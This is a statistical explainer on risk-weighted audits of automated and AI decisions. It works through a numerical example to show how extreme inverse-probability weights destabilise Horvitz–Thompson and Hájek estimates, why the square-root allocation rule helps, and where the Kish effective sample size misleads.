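# Extreme weights in risk-weighted audits of automated decisions, and how trimming and uniform mixing control them

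## Risk-weighted audits and the weights they produce

A risk-weighted audit checks a random sample of automated decisions. A scoring model estimates how likely each decision is to be wrong, and decisions with higher scores are more likely to be selected for review. To draw conclusions about all the decisions, the auditor corrects for this uneven selection by giving each reviewed decision a weight equal to the number of decisions it represents. Weights can run into the tens of thousands among the decisions rated safest, so a single error found there can dominate the estimated error rate. Auditors can cap the large weights after sampling or mix some uniform selection into the design beforehand, though both methods have drawbacks.

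### Finding errors and estimating their rate

Organisations audit only a sample of automated decisions because checking every one would defeat the purpose of automating them. The book chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation* describes Germany's rules for fully automated tax assessment, in place since January 2017, under which a risk management system picks out doubtful cases for an official to check by hand. AI systems that act at scale raise the same problem. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) studies a stream of AI decisions in which an expert can correct any single decision but cannot look at them all. In its model, nobody learns whether a decision was wrong unless somebody audits it.

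An audit of this kind aims to find errors so they can be corrected, and to estimate the error rate, which is the share of all decisions, reviewed or not, that are wrong. To find errors, reviewers should look where the score is high, but to estimate the error rate, they also need information about the decisions that nobody suspects.

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) runs one audit programme to find misreported tax and another to estimate how much tax people fail to pay by misreporting their income. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) explains that the first programme's operational audits favour tax returns that a scoring model marks as likely to need a large adjustment. The second, a research programme, examines about 15,000 returns a year, almost line by line. These returns are a stratified random sample, meaning that the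 IRS divides taxpayers into groups and selects at random within each group. Critics object that random audits burden taxpayers who did nothing wrong, while the operational audits, which the IRS has paid for anyway, add nothing to the estimate. The paper therefore tests designs that serve both purposes with a single set of audits.

Auditors often cannot drop the estimate. US federal guidelines of 2018 asked agencies for statistically valid estimates of improper payments, with a margin of error of 3% or better at 95% confidence, though later guidelines leave more discretion. To produce its estimates, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, reviews a stratified random sample of about 37,500 claims per reporting period. An earlier sample of about 6,000 claims was too small to give rates by contractor or type of service. CMS may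 also recover the overpayments it finds, so even an audit designed for estimation corrects some errors. German law adds random selection to a system designed to find errors. According to *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020), a report by the state audit office Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz, the tax code has since 2016 required risk management systems to send officials a sufficient number of randomly chosen cases for full review. Officials may not limit their review to the points the system flagged.

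An auditor who cares only about catching errors still needs the overall error rate. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), a paper on checking the reasoning of language models, shows that the error rate among answers released without review equals the overall error rate times the share of errors that reviewers missed, divided by the share of answers that they left unreviewed. With the review budget and the overall rate fixed, the share of errors caught determines the error rate among unreviewed answers, and vice versa. The paper evaluates scores on a held-out set where the overall rate is available, but an auditor of live decisions has to estimate it.

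### From risk score to weight

Here, an error is a decision that a careful reviewer would mark as wrong, and we assume reviewers make no mistakes. Before any review, a model gives each decision a risk score, which is higher for decisions with a higher predicted chance of error. The score can come from the deciding system itself, with lower confidence giving a higher score, or from a separate model that checks the system's decisions.

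A decision's inclusion probability, π, is the chance, set before sampling, that the audit selects it for review. Its weight is 1/π. A decision with a 1 in 500 chance of review has a weight of 500, so if the audit selects it, it stands for itself and 499 unreviewed decisions. National statistical offices start from the same weights in their surveys (reviewed in Haziza and Beaumont, 2017, *Construction of Weights in Surveys*).

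Suppose an organisation makes 1,000,000 automated decisions and can pay for 2,000 reviews. Its risk score sorts the decisions into a high, a medium and a low band. The organisation believes the low band is free of errors, and it is nearly right, since only 0.1% of those decisions are wrong. But the band is so large that it contains 900 errors, as many as the medium band and almost as many as the high one. The true error rate over all decisions is 0.28%.

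The organisation uses a risk-only design, in which inclusion probabilities depend on the score alone. The design allocates three quarters of the budget to the high band and leaves an expected 20 reviews for the low band.

| Band | Decisions | Share wrong | Errors | Expected reviews | Inclusion probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 1,500 | 15% | 6.67 |
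| Medium | 90,000 | 1% | 900 | 480 | 0.533% | 187.5 |
| Low | 900,000 | 0.1% | 900 | 20 | 0.00222% | 45,000 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 2,800 | 2,000 | | |

A uniform design with the same budget would give every decision a weight of 500. Here the largest weight is 6,750 times the smallest.

The expected reviews are averages because the audit selects each decision independently, with its own probability, a method called Poisson sampling. Its main inconvenience, as Skalnes and Oberst (2026) point out in *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference*, is that the inclusion probabilities add up to the expected number of reviews, while the actual number varies from draw to draw. In the example, the total has a mean of 2,000 and a standard deviation of about 42, and the low band's count has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of about 4.5. Skalnes and Oberst recommend a variant that keeps the sample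 size fixed, and they prove that in large samples its variance is never higher than under Poisson sampling. All the figures for the example assume independent selection because it makes the arithmetic simpler.

Assuming that reviewers make no mistakes can distort an audit's results when the errors it looks for are rare. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, work through a case in which one item in a thousand breaks the rules and the labeller wrongly flags one harmless item in a thousand. About half of the flagged items are then false alarms. Weighting adjusts only for how items were selected, so it does not correct these mistakes.

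### The Horvitz–Thompson estimator

Dividing the errors found by the decisions reviewed can greatly overstate the error rate. In the example, the reviewers can expect to find about 155 errors in 2,000 decisions, nearly all of them in the high band. That gives a rate of 7.7%, almost 28 times the true one. Haziza and Beaumont show more generally that, for samples of fixed size, the relative bias of the unweighted figure grows in proportion to the correlation between the thing measured and the inclusion probability. A good risk score produces this correlation, so the bias grows as the score gets better at directing reviewers to errors.

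The Horvitz–Thompson estimator repairs this. It is the sum of the weights of the errors found, divided by the number of decisions. With the expected finds of the example, the high band contributes 150 errors at 6.67 each, which makes 1,000. The medium band contributes 4.8 at 187.5, which makes 900, and the low band 0.02 at 45,000, which makes another 900. The sum is 2,800, the true number of errors. (No actual audit finds a fiftieth of an error, of course: it usually finds none in the low band, and occasionally it finds one that adds 45,000 to the sum.)

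The estimator is unbiased, which means that its average over all the samples the design could draw equals the true rate. Write N for the number of decisions. For decision i, let yᵢ be 1 if the decision is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let Iᵢ be 1 if the audit selects it and 0 if not. The average of Iᵢ over all possible samples is πᵢ, so:

Average of the estimate = (1/N) × Σ (average of Iᵢ) × yᵢ/πᵢ

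= (1/N) × Σ πᵢ × yᵢ/πᵢ

= (1/N) × Σ yᵢ, which is the true error rate.

The estimate is unbiased even if the risk score is worthless, because each πᵢ cancels as long as the auditor recorded the probabilities that the design actually used. This holds whatever yᵢ measures. Haziza and Beaumont stress that survey statisticians construct weights without looking at the outcomes, so one set of weights can be used for every question. For example, an auditor could replace yᵢ with the money lost through each decision and get an unbiased estimate of the average loss.

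Dobi and colleagues run a system at Pinterest that estimates every day what share of views went to content violating a given policy. A risk score from the platform's safety models guides the sampling but is never used as a label. Their estimator is a ratio rather than the plain Horvitz–Thompson sum, but it relies on the same reweighting. In production, using the score raised the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11, depending on the policy, compared with sampling by number of views alone. In a simulation, they then degraded the score's ability to tell violating items from harmless ones. The bias of the estimate stayed below 0.3% of the true value, which is within the simulation's noise, but the confidence interval widened by 27% under moderate degradation and by 63% under severe degradation.

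An unbiased estimator can still be imprecise. Unbiasedness means only that the estimates would average 0.28% over many hypothetical audits. The organisation has one sample, and the estimate from it can be far from 0.28%.

Without a random design, the labels alone barely limit what the error rate could be. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), a paper on auditing model outputs sorted by the model's stated confidence, separates what the labels establish alone from what the sampling adds. Suppose reviewers found 155 errors among 2,000 decisions from a total of 1,000,000, and nobody knew how those 2,000 had entered the sample. The remaining 998,000 could all be right or all be wrong, so the error rate could be anywhere between 0.016% and 99.8%. In the paper's scheme, confidence only divides the outputs into groups. The statistical validity comes from sampling randomly within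 each group and weighting the groups by size.

The closely related Hájek estimator divides the total weight of the errors found by the total weight of all reviewed decisions. Liu and Fan (2021) note in *Biased-sample empirical likelihood weighting* that this rescaling makes the weights add up to one.

### Decisions that no weight can represent

The cancellation in the proof requires every π to be above zero. A rule such as "review only the top scores" breaks this condition for almost the whole population. The 2,000 highest-scoring decisions then have an inclusion probability of one, and therefore a weight of one, while the other 998,000 have an inclusion probability of zero. Even if those 2,000 included all 1,000 errors in the high band, the estimate would be 0.10%, because the audit would miss the other 1,800 errors every time it was repeated.

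If some kinds of decision are never reviewed, no choice of weights can fill the gap, because weights apply only to decisions that a reviewer has seen. The organisation could fill it with a model's predictions, but the estimate would then depend on the model's accuracy where nobody checks it. Henderson and colleagues tried this on IRS data. When they selected the returns with the highest predicted adjustments and used the model to estimate the rest, the bias was substantial. Small amounts of random selection reduced it greatly. They nevertheless judged the lack of a guarantee against bias unacceptable for many public policy settings, which seems right where an agency has to defend its figure.

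Haziza and Beaumont note that surveys often give some units zero probability of selection, a problem they call under-coverage. In an audit, zero probabilities can come from a hard cut-off in the score or from decisions that never received a score. Dobi and colleagues guard against both by giving unscored items a typical score, such as the day's median, and adding a small constant to every score, so that each item has some chance of selection.

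Gibbs and colleagues give every decision a positive chance of being audited. They audit every decision whose confidence falls below a threshold and spot-check the rest with a small probability γ. Each error found moves the threshold by an amount proportional to the decision's weight, 1/π. They aim to hold the share of errors that escape auditing at a chosen target, and they prove that the expected share misses the target by at most (1/η + 1/γ)/n, where η is the step size of the threshold's adjustments and n is the expected number of errors. The term 1/γ is the weight of a spot-checked decision, which is finite for any positive γ but can be very large. If γ is the low band's 1 in 45,000 and n is 2,800, that term alone adds about 16 to the bound, which makes the bound uninformative because a share cannot exceed 1.

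## Why one low-risk error can dominate the estimate

A single low-band error adds 45,000 to the Horvitz–Thompson sum, which raises the estimated error rate by 4.5 percentage points (pp), sixteen times the true rate of 0.28%. Nothing else in the sample can lower the estimate, because other errors add to the sum and correct decisions add nothing.

### The variance under independent selection

The variance of an estimate measures how widely the results of repeated audits would scatter around their average, and its square root is the standard deviation. For the Horvitz–Thompson estimator it takes two steps to derive. The selection indicator Iᵢ, which is either 1 or 0, has a variance of πᵢ(1 − πᵢ). Because selection is independent, the variances of the separate terms simply add up:

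Variance = (1/N²) × Σ (yᵢ/πᵢ)² × πᵢ(1 − πᵢ)

= (1/N²) × Σ yᵢ × (1/πᵢ − 1)

The second line holds because yᵢ is 0 or 1, so squaring it changes nothing. Correct decisions contribute nothing, and each error contributes its weight minus one. Kott and Bailey, in *The Theory and Practice of Maximal Brewer Selection with Poisson PRN Sampling*, give a formula of the same form for US farm surveys, with the squared difference between each farm's value and a model's prediction in place of yᵢ.

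In the example, the 1,000 errors in the high band contribute about 5.67 each, or 5,700 in total. The 900 in the medium band contribute 186.5 each, or 168,000 in total. The 900 in the low band contribute 44,999 each, or 40.5 million in total, which is more than 99% of the sum across all three bands. Taking the square root of that sum and then dividing by a million gives a standard deviation of 0.638 pp, more than twice the error rate being estimated. A uniform design with the same 2,000 reviews has a standard deviation of 0.118 pp. For estimating this error rate, 2,000 risk-weighted reviews are therefore only as precise as a far smaller number of uniform ones, which statisticians describe as a smaller effective sample size.

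### What a single audit reports

The standard deviation of 0.638 pp describes almost none of the audits that could actually happen. The chance of missing all 900 errors in the low band is (1 − 1/45,000)⁹⁰⁰, or about 98%. Those audits report about 0.19%, the share of all decisions that are errors in the other two bands. Nearly all the remaining 2% find exactly one low-band error and report a rate near 4.7%. (About one audit in 5,000 finds two or more and reports at least 9%.)

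The average of these results is the true rate, 0.28%, because the estimator is unbiased. But about 96% of audits come out too low, and only about 7% land within a tenth of the true rate, mostly because they happened to find unusually many errors in the medium band. An organisation that audited once a year could expect to report about 0.19% for decades and then 4.7% in one year, even though its decisions had not changed.

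The more common estimate, 0.19%, is also the more misleading one. It looks stable from one audit to the next, and a confidence interval computed from the errors found will usually miss the true rate too. An estimate of 4.7% after years of 0.19% would prompt questions, and somebody would soon notice that it depends on a single decision.

Suppose the organisation is right that the low band contains no errors. The true rate is then 0.19%, and the 40.5 million disappears from the variance. The standard deviation of the risk-only design falls to 0.042 pp, against 0.097 pp for a uniform sample. The risk-only design's standard deviation can therefore be less than half that of uniform sampling or more than five times as large, depending on whether the score is right about decisions that almost nobody reviews.

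The risk-only design loses its advantage when the low band contains only about 17 errors, or one in 52,000 decisions. At that point the two variances are equal. An auditor who reviews 20 low-band decisions cannot tell whether the band has more or fewer errors than that. Even if the band had 900 errors, 98% of audits would find none there, the same result as in a band with no errors.

### The square-root rule

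Suppose the auditor wants only to estimate the error rate, and so chooses the inclusion probabilities πᵢ that give the smallest variance. Nobody knows before the audit which decisions are wrong, so the auditor has to work with pᵢ, the probability that decision i is an error. Replacing yᵢ with pᵢ in the formula gives the expected variance. The "minus one" part does not depend on the design, so the auditor needs to minimise Σ pᵢ/πᵢ while keeping the sum of the πᵢ equal to the budget, n.

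A small increase in πᵢ lowers this sum at the rate pᵢ/πᵢ². If that rate were higher for one decision than for another, the auditor could move some probability from the second to the first and reduce the variance at no cost. At the minimum, pᵢ/πᵢ² is therefore the same for every decision, which means:

πᵢ = n × √pᵢ / Σ √pⱼ

Inclusion probabilities should be proportional to the square root of the error probability (capped at one, though no decision reaches the cap here). The risk-only design is so far from this that one extra review in its low-risk band reduces the variance about 456,000 times as much as one extra review in its high-risk band.

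The rule is a special case of an old result. Kott and Bailey use a Lagrangian to derive the general version, in which inclusion probabilities should be proportional to the standard deviation of whatever the model leaves unexplained about each unit. For a rare error, that standard deviation is very nearly √p. Survey statisticians usually name the idea after Jerzy Neyman, who worked out in 1934 how to divide a sample among groups to minimise the variance. Tschuprow had already published a proof in 1923, according to J.N.K. Rao's history of the field in Statistics Canada's *Survey Methodology* (2005).

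In the example, the rule assigns about 156 reviews to the high band, 443 to the medium band and 1,401 to the low band. The resulting estimate has a standard deviation of 0.091 pp, which is moderately lower than under uniform sampling. The rule achieves this by assigning 70% of the reviews to the band with the lowest risk.

### Why allocation proportional to risk overshoots

An auditor who wants to find errors has good reason to sample the high band more heavily than the square-root rule does. A review there is 100 times as likely to uncover an error as one in the low band, no matter how many reviews came before it. But each additional high-band review improves the estimate less than the last. Once the high band's weights are small, shrinking them further hardly helps, and shifting reviews there makes the low band's weights larger.

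One compromise is to make the chance of review proportional to risk, so that a decision 100 times as likely to be wrong is 100 times as likely to be reviewed. Some surveys similarly sample businesses or farms in proportion to their size. This works for farms because a farm twice the size tends to grow about twice as much. Dividing each farm's harvest by its inclusion probability then gives roughly the same number, so the estimate depends little on which farms are sampled. More generally, Strief and Meeden write in *Weights and Horvitz-Thompson* that the estimator works best when the quantity measured is roughly proportional to the selection probability.

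A higher risk score makes an error more likely, but every error counts the same (yᵢ = 1), whereas a larger farm usually has a larger harvest. Under the proportional design, dividing by πᵢ therefore gives 1,400 for a low-band error and 14 for a high-band one. Even for farms, sampling in full proportion to size can be too much. Kott and Bailey report that K.R.W. Brewer recommended raising size to a power between ½ and 1, and thought ¾ sensible for many surveys. For audits of rare errors, the appropriate power is at the bottom of that range.

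The proportional design is exactly as precise as uniform sampling, which ignores the score. Substituting πᵢ = n × pᵢ / Σ pⱼ into the variance term Σ pᵢ/πᵢ gives (N/n) × Σ pⱼ, and so does substituting the uniform πᵢ = n/N. The square-root rule lies halfway between the two designs in how strongly it uses the score.

| Design | Reviews in high, medium and low band | Largest weight | Standard deviation | The same, if the low band is clean |
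|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 20 / 180 / 1,800 | 500 | 0.118 pp | 0.097 pp |
| Square root of risk | 156 / 443 / 1,401 | 642 | 0.091 pp | 0.050 pp |
| Proportional to risk | 714 / 643 / 643 | 1,400 | 0.118 pp | 0.037 pp |
| Risk-only | 1,500 / 480 / 20 | 45,000 | 0.638 pp | 0.042 pp |

The risk-only design favors the high band more than sampling in proportion to risk would, since its inclusion probabilities fall 6,750-fold from the high to the low band while the risk falls 100-fold. Even when the low band contains no errors, this design is not the most precise in the table, because it samples the high band so heavily that it samples too little of the medium band.

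All this assumes that the auditor knows the error probabilities, but the problem arose because an organisation was wrong about them. The square-root rule gives some protection against such mistakes. Suppose the low band's estimated risk is 1 in 100,000 when the true risk is 1 in 1,000. The square-root rule then reviews 379 low-band decisions instead of 1,401, and the estimate's standard deviation rises from 0.091 to 0.149 pp. Under proportional allocation, the low band's reviews drop from 643 to 9, and the standard deviation rises from 0.118 to 0.927 pp. The hundredfold mistake about risk distorts the relative inclusion probabilities by a factor of roughly 10 under the square-root rule and 100 under proportional allocation. Neither rule helps if the auditor accepts the organisation's claim and enters a risk of zero, since both then give the low band no reviews.

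### The circus elephants

Statisticians have argued about this kind of failure for more than fifty years, usually through a story. In *The Circus Example*, Basu (1971) imagines a circus owner who wants to estimate the total weight of his 50 elephants by weighing only one. Three years ago an elephant called Sambo was of average weight, and the trainer thinks he still is, so the owner plans to weigh Sambo and multiply by 50.

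In Basu's story, the circus statistician objects that a hand-picked elephant cannot give an unbiased estimate, so he and the owner compromise. They give Sambo a selection probability of 99/100 and each of the other 49 elephants a probability of 1/4,900. The draw picks Sambo, and the owner plans to multiply his weight by 50. But the statistician uses the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which he has read is the right one, and it multiplies Sambo's weight by 100/99. If the draw had picked Jumbo, the big elephant, the estimate would have been 4,900 times Jumbo's weight.

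Suppose each elephant weighs 4 tonnes, so that the herd weighs 200. The estimate is then 4.04 tonnes with probability 0.99 and 19,600 tonnes with probability 0.01, which averages to exactly 200. *Basu on Survey Sampling* (2011) says the point of the story is that the estimator is unbiased yet far from the true total in every possible sample. The audit example has the same structure, with 0.19% corresponding to Sambo and 4.7% to Jumbo, though its usual estimate is at least of the right order of magnitude.

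Critics concluded that unbiasedness is a poor guide to how an estimator will perform on a single sample. *Smoothing, Sampling, and Basu's elephants* (Einbeck, Augustin and Singer, 2007) extended the warning to curve fitting, where similar weights appear, and urged caution with bias-minimising weights in general. *Bayesian Ideas in Survey Sampling* (Di Zio, Liseo and Ranalli, 2023) reports that the criticism led to several attempts to rebuild the foundations of survey sampling, using statistical models where statisticians had relied on the random design alone.

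Defenders of the estimator blame the design. Wu, replying to discussants in *Survey Methodology*, accepts that the estimator "failed miserably" with the elephants. He attributes such failures to selection probabilities that are very unequal but only weakly related to what the survey measures, and he holds that the design and the estimator should be chosen together. Sambo's selection probability was 4,851 times that of any other elephant, although he weighed about the same. On this view, nobody should have combined that design with that estimator. The same objection applies to the risk-only audit, which favours high-band errors even more strongly over low-band errors that count just as much.

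The defenders also have a counterexample, which Datta and Polson (2026), in *Inverse Probability Weighting*, trace to Robins and Ritov and to Wasserman. It has so many unknown quantities that the data contain no information about most of them, and a Bayesian analysis that ignores the selection probabilities can give the wrong answer. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator remains unbiased, and its variance stays bounded as long as no selection probability falls below a fixed positive limit. One Bayesian reply, an estimator by Li, is close to the unweighted share of positives in the sample. In Datta and Polson's simulations, it had the smallest mean squared error of the estimators compared when outcomes were unrelated to selection. They also show that it is biased when the two are correlated, so in the worked example it would overstate the error rate about as much as the unweighted share does.

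The critics are right that an unbiased estimate can be useless, but dropping the weights altogether would do more harm here than keeping them. The audit lacks a limit on how small the selection probabilities can get, which the defenders' example includes.

### Whether the Hájek estimator helps

Di Zio and colleagues remark that the circus statistician could have kept his job by using the Hájek estimator, which divides by the sum of the sampling weights. With only one elephant in the sample, its sampling weight, whether 4,900 or 100/99, appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. The estimated average is then the elephant's measured body weight, and the estimated total is 50 times that, as the owner wanted. Liu and Fan also note that this rescaling can often sharply reduce the instability caused by small probabilities, so it might stabilize the audit's estimate too.

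It does not, because the errors are rare. Write R for the true error rate. To a first approximation, the variance of the Hájek estimator is

(1/N²) × Σ (yᵢ − R)² × (1/πᵢ − 1)

where the sum now runs over all decisions, right and wrong. The estimator improves on Horvitz–Thompson when subtracting R makes the values much smaller, as it does with elephants that all weigh about the same. For an error, subtracting 0.0028 from 1 leaves 0.9972, so the 900 low-band errors contribute almost as much as before. Each correct decision, which contributed nothing to the Horvitz–Thompson variance, now contributes a little. In the example the two effects nearly cancel, and the standard deviation is 0.638 pp with either estimator.

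The Hájek estimator is worse when the low band is clean. The audit reviews about 20 low-band decisions, give or take 4.5, and each one adds 45,000 to the sum of the weights, so the sum varies by about 20% from audit to audit. The estimator divides by this noisy estimate of the number of decisions instead of the known total of 1,000,000, which raises the standard deviation from 0.042 to about 0.057 pp. An exact calculation puts it closer to 0.062 pp, because the approximation understates the effect of dividing by a small sum.

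Datta and Polson list three situations, taken from a textbook by Särndal and colleagues, in which the Hájek estimator has the lower variance: when the values lie close to their average, when the sample size varies although all inclusion probabilities are equal, and when large values go with small inclusion probabilities. A risk-weighted audit for rare errors fits none of them, since a useful score gives errors larger inclusion probabilities than correct decisions. In their simulations, Hájek's advantage was also smaller at lower rates. The mean squared error of Horvitz–Thompson was more than four times that of Hájek when the underlying rates lay between 60% and 90%, but only 1.6 times when they lay between 10% and 40%, and error rates in an audit can be far below 10%.

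The comparison would change greatly if the auditor estimated the share of *correct* decisions instead. Summing the weights of the correct decisions in the sample and dividing by 1,000,000 gives an estimate with a standard deviation of about 20 pp, so it would often exceed 100%. Subtracting the estimated error rate from 100% measures the same share with a standard deviation of 0.638 pp. Strief and Meeden show this sensitivity in a simulated population of 2,000 units, where adding 400 to every value raised the average error of the Horvitz–Thompson estimator from 4.6 to 9.0. With rescaled weights, the average error was 5.1 both before and after the change. An auditor who uses Horvitz–Thompson should therefore always code the rare outcome as 1.

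Using the risk score in the estimator hardly helps either. The difference estimator, which Wu discusses, sums the predicted risks of all decisions, then corrects that total by adding the weighted gaps between outcome and prediction in the sample. It is unbiased whatever the predictions are. But a perfectly calibrated prediction for the low band is 0.001, so an error found there leaves a gap of 0.999, which the audit multiplies by 45,000. With perfectly calibrated predictions in all three bands, the standard deviation falls only from 0.638 to 0.637 pp. Liu and Fan quote Robins and colleagues, who conclude that when a few units in a sample have extremely large weights relative to the rest, no estimator of the average is guaranteed to perform well.

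## Kish effective sample size and what it misses

Auditors usually measure the precision lost to unequal weights with the Kish effective sample size, named after the survey statistician Leslie Kish, who published the underlying formula in 1965. It is easy to compute because it needs only the weights, but for a risk-weighted audit it can be wrong by a factor of several hundred.

### The formula and its assumptions

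Take n reviewed decisions with weights wᵢ and outcomes yᵢ, and estimate the average outcome by the weighted mean, Σwᵢyᵢ / Σwᵢ. Suppose that the outcomes are uncorrelated with one another, and that they all have the same expected value and the same variance σ², whatever their weights. Treating the weights as fixed numbers gives:

Variance of the weighted mean = σ² × Σwᵢ² / (Σwᵢ)²

An unweighted mean of m such outcomes has a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the Kish effective sample size:

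m = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²

A second form shows what drives it. Write w̄ for the average weight and CV for the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the weights divided by w̄. The average squared weight is then w̄² × (1 + CV²), so:

m = (n × w̄)² / (n × w̄² × (1 + CV²)) = n / (1 + CV²)

Kish's effective sample size is the actual sample size divided by 1 + CV², where CV is the coefficient of variation of the weights. When the weights are equal, the CV is zero and the effective size equals the actual size. The divisor is the design effect from weighting. In general, a design effect is the variance of an estimate under the design in use, divided by its variance under simple random sampling with the same number of reviews.

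Kish's formula assumes equal expected values, but in that case an unweighted estimate would do as well or better, as Spencer (2000) points out in *An Approximate Design Effect for Unequal Weighting*. The formula therefore measures the precision lost to weighting in situations where the weights aren't needed.

In the worked example, the weights sum to 1,000,000 and the squared weights to about 40.5 billion. The Kish effective sample size is 24.7, and the design effect from weighting is 81. The 20 low-band reviews carry 90% of the total weight, so the effective size is only slightly above 20. Adding 1,500 more reviews in the high band would leave it at about 25.

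### Computing it before the audit

The auditor can work out this figure before anyone reviews a decision. Averaged over all possible samples, the sum of the weights is N, the number of decisions. A decision contributes 1/πᵢ² to the sum of squares with probability πᵢ, so that sum averages Σ 1/πᵢ over all decisions. The planned Kish size is therefore:

N² / Σ(1/πᵢ) = N / (average weight over all decisions)

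The average weight over all 1,000,000 decisions is 40,517, which again gives 24.7.

The planned effective sample size is also safer to use than one computed from the sample. The Kish size is about 20 if the sample contains 15 low-band reviews and about 30 if it contains 25, and that variation is harmless. But if the design had left the low band an expected 2 reviews, the planned size would be about 2.5, and roughly one sample in seven would contain no low-band reviews. For those samples the formula would give about 590, making them look better only because the largest weights are missing.

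Potter and Zheng's *Methods and Issues in Trimming Extreme Weights in Sample Surveys* gives a real example of this instability. They drew 1,000 samples of 1,000 US census tracts each, using the same design every time, with larger tracts more likely to be selected. The design effect from weighting averaged 1.35 but reached 23.8 in the worst sample. The largest weight in any sample was 12,864, against an average of about 73, and one weight that large is enough to produce a design effect near 24. An auditor who drew one of the ordinary samples would have had no warning that the same design could produce such an extreme weight.

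### Where the formula fails

The Kish size of the worked example is 25 whether the low band contains 900 errors or none, because the formula does not include errors, even though the precision of the estimate depends heavily on them. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) defines effective sample size as the number of uniformly sampled decisions that would give the same accuracy. This number, called the variance-based effective sample size here, measures precision directly.

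For the Horvitz–Thompson estimator it has a simple form. A uniform sample of m reviews gives every decision the weight N/m. In the variance formula of the previous section, each error contributes its weight minus one, so the two designs have equal variance when N/m equals the average weight of the errors under the risk-weighted design. Hence:

Variance-based effective sample size = N / (average weight over all errors)

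The planned Kish size uses the average weight of all decisions, where the variance-based size uses the average weight of the errors. The two sizes agree when errors are distributed over the weights as decisions are, for instance if 0.28% of every band were wrong. In the example, the 2,800 errors have an average weight of 14,527, and the variance-based size is 69. If the low band has no errors, the remaining 1,900 errors have an average weight of only 92, and the size is about 10,800.

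| Design | Planned Kish size | Variance-based size | The same, if the low band is clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Square root of risk | 1,675 | 3,390 | 7,690 |
| Proportional to risk | 786 | 2,000 | 13,570 |
| Risk-only | 25 | 69 | 10,830 |

Kish's formula always ranks the uniform design first because 1 + CV² is never below one. An auditor who chose a design by this figure would reject the square-root rule, even though 2,000 reviews under that rule give as precise an estimate as 3,390 under the uniform design.

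Kish's formula assumes that outcomes are unrelated to the weights, but a risk-weighted audit links them on purpose. The outcome of a high-band decision has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and that of a low-band decision has a variance of about 0.001. The audit uses a risk score so that the weights are small where outcomes vary most, and the formula does not account for the precision this adds.

Survey statisticians know this limit well. Henry (2011), in *Weight Adjustment Methods and Their Impact on Sample-Based Inference*, warns that people easily mistake Kish's measure for the increase in an estimate's variance, although no survey variable appears in it. She adds that Kish himself named cases where unequal weights are much more efficient than equal ones, such as business surveys in which some groups vary more than others. Little and Vartivarian (2005), in *Does Weighting for Nonresponse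 Increase the Variance of Survey Means?*, call the formula a good approximation when the variable behind the weights is only weakly associated with the outcome. In their simulations, an estimate with more variable weights could have the smaller variance. (They study weights that correct for people who do not answer, and part of their gain comes from estimating those weights from the sample, which an audit with fixed probabilities does not do.)

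The correlation between weights and outcomes is also not enough to tell whether weighting raises the variance. Potter and Zheng observe that unequal weights tend to raise the variance when data and weights are positively correlated, and can lower it when the correlation is negative. In the audit the correlation is negative, because errors have smaller weights on average than correct decisions. The variance is still 29 times that of a uniform sample, because the score makes the weights vary much more than the risks do.

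In the example, Kish's figure is too low in both scenarios, but it can also be too high. Suppose an audit reviews decisions almost uniformly, except for 1,000 decisions of a new type that its score rates as very safe and that each get a weight of 45,000. The planned Kish size is about 1,840, which looks fine. If half of those 1,000 decisions are wrong and the total number of errors is still 2,800, the variance-based size is only about 118. A small group with huge weights barely changes the average weight over all decisions, which determines the Kish size, but it can dominate the average over the errors, which determines the variance-based size.

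Kish's formula does suit quantities unrelated to the risk score. Suppose the reviewers also record whether each case file is complete, and that half of all files are complete, with no relation to the score. The weighted share of complete files then has a standard deviation of about 10 pp, the same as about 25 uniform reviews would give. With 2,000 uniform reviews, it would be 1.1 pp.

### Formulas that bring in the outcome

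Spencer derived a design effect for the case where outcomes and selection probabilities are correlated. He fits a straight line to the outcomes of all decisions, with the selection probability as the explanatory variable. Write D for the planned design effect from weighting, ρ for the correlation between outcome and selection probability, α for the intercept of the line, and σ for the standard deviation of the outcome. His approximation is:

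Design effect ≈ (1 − ρ²) × D + (α/σ)² × (D − 1)

When ρ = 0 and α/σ is small, this expression is close to Kish's value. To use the expression after an audit, one replaces D with 1 + CV² from the sampled weights and estimates the other quantities from the sample.

In the worked example it hardly helps. D is 81, ρ is 0.19 and α/σ is 0.028, so the approximation gives 78, and with a clean low band it gives 77. The true design effects are 29 and 0.18. The trouble lies in two terms that the short formula leaves out. With e for a decision's distance from the fitted line, and covariances taken over all decisions, the exact design effect adds:

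(n / (N × σ²)) × [Cov(e², w) + 2α × Cov(e, w)]

Spencer drops the two terms because both are zero if the distances are independent of the selection probabilities. That can be true for a quantity such as income, but not for a yes-or-no outcome when the score predicts errors. Outcomes then scatter more widely around the line where errors are common, so the squared distances are large where the weights are small. In the example, the first term alone is about −49, accounting for nearly the whole gap between 78 and 29. Henry objects that Spencer offers neither evidence nor advice on when the dropped terms are negligible.

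Henry and Valliant (2015), in *A design effect measure for calibration weighting in single-stage samples*, extend the approach to calibrated weights, which statisticians adjust after sampling so that weighted totals match known ones. An auditor could calibrate to the number of decisions in each band. Write u for the part of the outcome that the calibration variables leave unexplained, σᵤ for its standard deviation, and α now for its average. The version in Henry's dissertation is:

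Design effect = D × σᵤ²/σ² + (n / (N × σ²)) × [Cov(u², w) − 2α × Cov(u, w)]

The shortened form keeps only the first term, D × σᵤ²/σ². Calibrating to the three bands explains less than 4% of the variance in errors, so the shortened form again gives 78, while the full form gives 29.

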